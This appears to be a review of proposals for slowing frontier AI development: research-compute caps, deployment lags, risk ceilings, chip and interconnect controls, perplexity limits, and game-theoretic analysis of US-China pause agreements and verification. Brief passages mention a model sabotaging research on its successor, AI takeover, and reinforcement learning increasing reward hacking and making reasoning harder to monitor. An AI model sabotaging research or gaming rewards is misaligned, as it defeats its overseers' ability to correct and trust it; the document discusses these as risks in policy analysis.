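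Reducing R&D's share of compute from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut. A tenfold cut in R&D compute would make a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips take about six times as long. By the same algebra, a 4.4-fold cut would make it take about three times as long.

In practice the stock isn't fixed, so the cap would allow more research compute as the company bought chips. If the company's total compute doubled every six months, a 15% cap would keep its research compute about 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap. A regulator who wanted to stop research compute from growing would have to halve the percentage every six months.

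Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to prepare stricter and more lasting rules. They published the plan quickly and have little confidence in its details.

The cap would at first give customers more access to existing AI, but they would wait longer for better models. In a version of the example that limits capabilities work to 20% of compute, the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for safety research and misuse detection each rise from 4% to 11%. The extra sales could also help the company buy more chips, which would be available for research if the cap ended.

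#### Hidden and mislabelled compute

According to Lifland, a company could evade nearly any limit on AI development by following the rules on the chips that auditors know about and breaking them on others. Even a rule that doesn't limit compute, such as a ban on using the newest model for research, would need auditors to check that the company wasn't running the model on hidden chips.

A company could also hire an outside firm to generate training data with the company's model, count the compute as serving a customer, and then train on the results. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Harsh penalties and protection for whistleblowers would help enforce the agreement.

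The hardest problem may be deciding what counts as capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They would also ignore activities that need very little compute. They reject the simplest definition, which would cover everything an AI company does, because they think companies should be able to use their remaining compute for safety and that giving outsiders access to AI spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

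The AI Futures Project's earlier proposals try to stop companies from passing off capabilities research as safety research by requiring them to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that disguised its research this way would fund the research alone but share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might also keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting with 5% of compute for safety research, which would do little harm even if companies misused all of it, and raising the share to perhaps 25% if the system works.

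Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could get around their basic auditing method. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for research could be using 21%. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, its research would go about 18% faster than the cap was meant to allow. This error would make the cap weaker but still useful.

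#### Taxes, competitors and time lags

Calero would combine a hard cap on each company's R&D compute with a tax and a separate limit on single training runs. The tax would start at a level of compute that small companies never reach and rise steeply towards the cap. The limit on single runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one enormous model, and would be harder to evade because a large run is difficult to disguise.

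He thinks a cap suits dangers that might appear suddenly, such as loss of control, and a tax suits harms that grow more smoothly. A tax also lets the most valuable research continue. As AI becomes more profitable, companies will be willing to pay more tax, so research compute can grow and less of it stays unused. But this means the tax slows research less over time unless the government raises it. Companies could earn a higher cap by showing regulators that they can manage faster progress safely, which would give them a commercial reason to invest in safety research.

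Calero points out that a cap applied to each company separately restricts only the leaders, so competitors can catch up until several companies are equally advanced. A company might also get around the cap by splitting into parts that each get their own allowance. Research that others publish would still help a company whose own experiments had slowed. If the cap is voluntary, a company that adopts it may lose its lead. Larsen and Dean hope audits would make companies more willing to slow down together, because each could check that the others were keeping their promises.

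In the AI Futures Project's simulations, a fixed percentage limit also adds most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, whereas the group cares most about slowing the later stages. One alternative is a time lag that allows a company to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The lag has little effect while models improve slowly, but in a fast takeoff a nine-month-old model would be far behind the newest one, so research would slow much more. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage the research on its successor.

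elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better. Ideally they would use both, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag is more useful later. They also think the difference is small enough that advocates should choose whichever is politically easier.

#### Limiting the risk instead of the compute

Both kinds of rule restrict something that is only roughly related to danger. Regulators could instead require each company to keep its estimated risk of catastrophe below, say, 1% a month. A company that found a safer way to build AI could then move faster, and one whose model misbehaved would have to slow down or withdraw the model.

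Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares rules that fix shares of compute with rules that fix the level of risk. With fixed shares, regulators know roughly when each advance will arrive, but the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. Fixing the level of risk makes the date uncertain instead. Weak safety research could then mean years of delay, which a government that fears a rival may not accept.

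In the paper's main example, the danger from the final model is about 57 times the permitted level, so safety research must halve it nearly six times. Even if the developer uses all its compute for safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and the work takes at least 17 months. If fear of a rival limits development to 30 months, the developer can reach the permitted level in time only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Nobody has measured this productivity.

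The developer can come close to this minimum by doing only safety research at first, then repeating its original path with a smaller share of a larger stock of chips. At the lowest safety research productivity for which this method works, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, they could lose as little as 4.1%.

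A risk ceiling also needs someone to estimate the risk. The AI Futures Project would give this job to several independent assessors with the same access as employees, but expects companies to press them for low estimates. A government could also use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder to do with a compute cap that applies equally to everyone.

### Limits on chips and data centres

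A cap on research compute leaves the chips in place, and a company could return them to research within days if the cap failed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to a plan that would pause software progress while the world built far more chips. Limiting the total number of chips would avoid this problem and would also reduce how many copies of a new system could run, which a research cap doesn't do.

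The most direct limit is a moratorium on new data centres. The world's stock of AI chips has been tripling every year, so a one-year halt would leave developers with about a third of the compute they would otherwise have had, if the loss were spread evenly among them. By the same algebra as before, a takeoff that began at the end of the halt would take a little over twice as long.

A moratorium might not affect all developers equally, however, because it would not determine who used the existing chips, and demand for them already exceeds supply. A company that expected large rewards from AI research could take chips away from its customers or outbid other users. Research might then continue at nearly its old pace while hospitals, schools and small businesses paid more for AI or went without.

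Calero opposes moratoria partly because they affect harmless uses as much as research. They would hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little risk. They would also slow the spread of today's weaker AI, giving institutions less chance to adapt before stronger systems arrive. And engineers could still get more out of existing models with better software tools and instructions.

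#### Controls built into the chips

More selective controls could leave most uses of compute unaffected. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, compares advanced chips to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to make. Manufacturers can also build security into chips, much as phone makers already make stolen phones useless to thieves. For example, a chip could report its location, or connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its licence.

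Aguirre proposes limiting training to 10^27 FLOP, about twice the total used to train Grok 4, and limiting the running of a system to 10^20 FLOP per second. The second limit is roughly the combined rated speed of 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. It would directly address the danger from very fast AI. Its effect on the danger from large numbers of copies would depend on whether regulators treated thousands of cooperating copies as one system.

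Whoever controlled the licences could switch off a company's or a country's AI. Sastry and colleagues warn about this concentration of power, threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, regularly reviewing which chips need controls, and using compute controls only for risks that governments have to prevent in advance. Many AI chips already in use might also lack the necessary features, so regulators would need other ways to control them.

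#### Slower connections between chips

Another approach would let existing chips serve customers but make large training runs impractical. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests replacing the cables between racks of servers, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with ones that carry 100 megabytes a second. Monitoring devices on the cables could lower the limit to 100 kilobytes a second.

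Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters that take up two bytes each. During training, racks that work together have to exchange an update for every parameter, 200 gigabytes in all, many thousands of times. One exchange takes half a second over the original cables, 33 minutes at 100 megabytes a second and 23 days at 100 kilobytes a second. But text takes only about four bytes per token, so even the slowest link could carry the output of 500 agents each writing 50 tokens a second.

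Developers could partly get around this restriction by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. They could still run small experiments within a single rack. The restriction would therefore slow the training of large models much more than research on algorithms, and it would barely reduce the number of AI copies that could run. A government would need a separate limit on research to prevent a software overhang.

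In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks that the tools for checking what data centres are doing aren't ready for use. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably have to shut data centres down until inspectors could verify that the centres were only running existing models. Such a shutdown would be very disruptive for ordinary users.

### Using text prediction as the yardstick

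All limits on compute become weaker as developers learn to do more with the same chips. A limit on capability would avoid this problem if developers could agree on how to measure it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Under their proposal, companies would have to add safeguards before each further step (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

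The proposed limit would be based on log-perplexity, another name for the loss in scaling laws. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for tracking it after a model's initial training, before any reinforcement learning. Companies would agree not to go below a certain figure until their ability to understand and monitor AI had improved by a specified amount.

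*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, where lower is better. A model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would reach about 50% in the range where OpenAI expects those further abilities.

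The scores have recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the rate at 0.022 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year since then. A developer would need nearly three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. Companies that want to set a limit above that range may have to agree on it quickly.

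Measuring how well a model predicts text captures improvements in algorithms, which limits on compute miss. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer that measure, because AI research has sped up largely through more efficient use of compute.

#### What the measure misses

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures and offered to cooperate. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

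A limit on how well models can predict text can miss large differences in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Anthropic also warns, as Lorica reports, that a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. That could make the limit harmful, because experiments have often found that reinforcement learning makes reward hacking more common, and it may also make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. A company that could no longer improve its models' predictions might therefore produce models that were more capable and harder to oversee. It could also use the time under the limit to find better training methods, then advance quickly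 when the limit was raised.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies could also game the perplexity measure. For example, a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its score would make it look weaker than it was. An auditor would notice a missing letter, but a company could choose a less obvious gap.

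Pachocki also acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and that nobody knows how low they can go. OpenAI measured its scores on its own code, which competitors don't have. To compare scores, companies would need a shared collection of text that none of them had used for training. Even then, regulators could not tell from a score which dangerous tasks a model could do, so they would still need to test it for those directly.

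Larsen and colleagues think a limit on text prediction would be better than nothing but less effective than other ways of slowing AI, and that it could work as one of several rules. Adding a cap on research compute would address Kaplan's concern about reinforcement learning, because that training would count towards the cap.

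## How long can an agreement hold while compute keeps growing?

A country that caps its own companies' research gives its rivals a chance to catch up. Supporters of a long slowdown therefore want an agreement between the United States and China, the two leaders in AI. But if both countries keep adding chips, each would need less and less time to break the agreement and pull ahead.

### Two proposals for a halt

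Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, which wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) until 2040. In the plan's scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to stop racing. They let AI advance under a shared limit until it reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, then pause development and resume it in 2040. During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AIs in guarded data centres work on making more capable systems safe.

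Under Plan A, the two governments would jointly control sales of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would help locate the rest. Tradable permits for compute would restrain growth, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), but factories would keep making chips and the stock would still become much larger.

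The planners want to finish within a decade or two because they doubt the deal would last longer. Political relations could break down, as they did before the last US-Russian nuclear arms treaty expired in 2026. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might also gain a decisive advantage after a decade or more. And cheating would become almost impossible to detect once a university's computers could train dangerous AI.

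MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead proposes halting AI progress for as long as safety research needs, perhaps decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. People could keep using existing models.

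Countries would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities within 120 days. A cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so its owner could not easily carry out a banned run. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The United States and China could also limit yearly production to replacements and modest growth, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

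According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement, and the others could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. Some countries might never join, but MIRI argues in a LessWrong post that the agreement could still work if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

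### Gan's agreement clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan reuses the earlier equations for capability and danger to study how long two rivals would keep a pause if each would cheat whenever that was to its advantage.

#### How quickly can a cheat catch up?

Suppose that one country, the leader, is six months ahead of another, the follower. Both pause, and then the follower secretly resumes. Its capability rises each month by:

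own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability - follower's capability)

The last part of the formula is diffusion, the knowledge that spreads from the leader to the follower. It closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, but it fades as the gap closes, and the follower must then rely on its own slow research. The follower therefore takes 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

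If the follower waits a year before it cheats, the gap is the same, but both countries' compute has doubled twice, so the follower's own research is twice as fast. It then needs only 8.61 months to catch up, or 5.74 months if it waits two years.

The response window is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If the leader discovers the cheating within the window, it can resume before the follower overtakes it.

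#### How much monitoring would deter cheating?

Gan gives each outcome an illustrative value. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. If a country discovers cheating in time, it restarts its programme and both get 1.0, as in a race.

Let m be the average number of discoveries per month that monitoring would produce if a country were cheating, and let w be the response window in months. The chance of discovery within the window is:

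1 - e^(-m × w)

A country that cheats stands to gain 0.7 if it succeeds and lose 1.5 if its rival finds out in time. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of discovery reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. That requires:

m ≥ 0.383 / w

If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring to deter cheating. A monitoring rate of m discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher in a pause than in a race, so neither will accept a larger loss. They will therefore accept at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056, discoveries a month, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

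| Months into the pause | Response window | Discoveries needed per month | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The cost of enough monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay it. If monitoring costs half as much, they can keep the agreement until month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month pause is so close to its end that a country that cheats has no time to catch up before everyone restarts. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin.

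This amount of monitoring makes cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take enough monitoring to make 0.19 discoveries a month, about three and a half times the rate either country would pay for.

#### How much do the dates depend on the assumptions?

Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring as illustrations. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Changing one assumption at a time can move the end of the agreement by many months:

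| Change to the example | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months, not six | Month 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not half | Month 10.8 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

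At the start of the pause, a follower with equal compute catches up in 4.4 months, even without diffusion. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The countries could afford this at first if monitoring cost half as much, because they would then need a window of only 3.45 months.

The result also depends on what counts as a decisive advantage. Gan assumes that the follower gains something important by overtaking the paused leader. Once ahead, however, the follower no longer benefits from diffusion, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be. The leader would still finish the takeoff first even if it paused for the full 36 months, so this follower poses little threat to it if only finishing first matters.

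If two countries have equal capability, whichever cheats is ahead immediately. The agreement can never start if a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is decisive, but it can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress. The leader in the main example might also cheat. Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, but if growing compute shortens that time as well, the agreement may again end at month 12.4.

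The example assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if they race. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a race from the start carries an 80% risk. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

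The dates are therefore of little use as forecasts for a real treaty. The shrinking window is a more robust result, because it appears in every version that starts with any time to respond. It depends mainly on more compute speeding up research, which the evidence on AI research supports.

### Would limiting chip production stop the clock?

In Gan's equations, only growing compute shortens the response window during a pause, so the window would stop shrinking if the stock of chips were fixed. But software might keep improving. MIRI's proposed agreement cites an estimate that software efficiency grows threefold a year, compared with Gan's fourfold growth in compute, so better software could shorten the window almost as quickly as more chips.

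The next table applies Gan's formula to a follower that is six months behind the leader, has the same amount of compute and gets no help from diffusion. The calculation treats tripling software efficiency as equivalent to tripling research compute.

| What improves during the pause | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 months | 5.1 months | 5.1 months |
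| Software only | 4.6 months | 2.7 months | 1.6 months |
| Chips only | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| Both | 4.1 months | 1.4 months | 0.4 months |

At half of Gan's monitoring cost, an agreement between these rivals could last about two months if both chips and software kept improving, or about seven months if only software did. The agreement would have no time limit only if both stopped improving.

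Software might improve more slowly without large training runs, but a single discovery could shorten the time an agreement can hold, with little warning. The transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate cited in MIRI's proposal.

MIRI would therefore restrict research on more efficient training and better AI chips. It expects that inspectors could enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Plan A would instead make AI research public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* also favors this idea. If research were public, neither country could gain much by keeping a discovery to itself, but a secret project could use everything the others published.

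#### Hidden chips and open withdrawal

The location of chips can matter more than their number. The follower in the table uses as much compute as the leader, which would be hard to do secretly if inspectors were watching nearly all its chips. If it had hidden only 1.5% of its chips, its secret project would work at 12% of full speed under Gan's square-root rule for research compute. Without more hidden chips or better software, it would need about 41 months instead of five to make up the six-month lead.

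New chips, including those made for home computers, could still end up in secret projects. If production of consumer hardware nearly doubled from its current level, the options under Plan A would include requiring permits for that hardware or redesigning the chips so that they couldn't train AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

Monitoring does much less against a country that openly expels the inspectors. Everyone would know at once, but the country could immediately use all the chips it had accumulated. A production limit helps most in this case. MIRI considered going further by dismantling existing chips and their supply chain, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. It decided against this to preserve the benefits of today's AI, and instead relies on other countries being willing to intervene.

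Plan A relies partly on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes this standoff in detail but doesn't explain how the two governments would make decisions together. For example, they would need a way to decide whether a suspicious training run broke the rules, and the time left to respond would shrink while they argued.

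### What can inspectors verify now?

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international teams visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes them. Chips that securely report their own location would reduce the need for visits, but MIRI cites an estimate that such chips would take two to five years to develop.

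It is harder to be sure that a country has declared all its chips. MIRI thinks that data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. It is unsure about those with 1,000 and expects clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. New chips are easier to track than old ones because TSMC makes nearly all leading chips. Whistleblowers could reveal some of the chips that inspectors miss.

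Checking what the chips are doing is the least developed part. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that engineers could add to existing data centres:

1. Devices on the network cables record the data that passes between machines.
2. The data centre's owner keeps this record and gives the inspectors only a digital fingerprint of it, which would no longer match if the owner later changed the record.
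3. The inspectors pick random samples, and the owner loads the original data for those samples into an isolated computer.
4. That computer repeats the work and reports only what both sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether an approved model produced the output.

Random samples can be enough because a country that cheats for months has to avoid detection in every sample. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. These are goals for a working draft, not results from a finished system.

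A mismatch could also result from an innocent fault. If inspectors treated every fault as cheating, false alarms could destroy the agreement, but if they excused too many, one side could disguise cheating as a fault. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system for common errors and agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch. These investigations would use up part of the response window.

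The monitoring technology for Plan A will probably take one or two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten. If an agreement came sooner, MIRI proposes switching off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

### Would inspections expose secrets?

Governments might refuse inspections because data centres hold valuable models, customers' private information and perhaps military work. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the inspecting country is trying to steal all of it. In the proposed system, confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form, and each country uses equipment it trusts to check the other's.

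Even with better equipment, inspectors have to know where chips are to count them, and a rival could use the same information to plan an attack. MIRI regards this partly as an advantage, because countries may be less likely to cheat if others can disable their data centres. But a government that fears a surprise attack may see this exposure as a reason not to sign.

Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's cost of monitoring covers only resources, not this threat. If fear of exposure doubled the cost for even one of the two countries, the agreement in the main example could never start.
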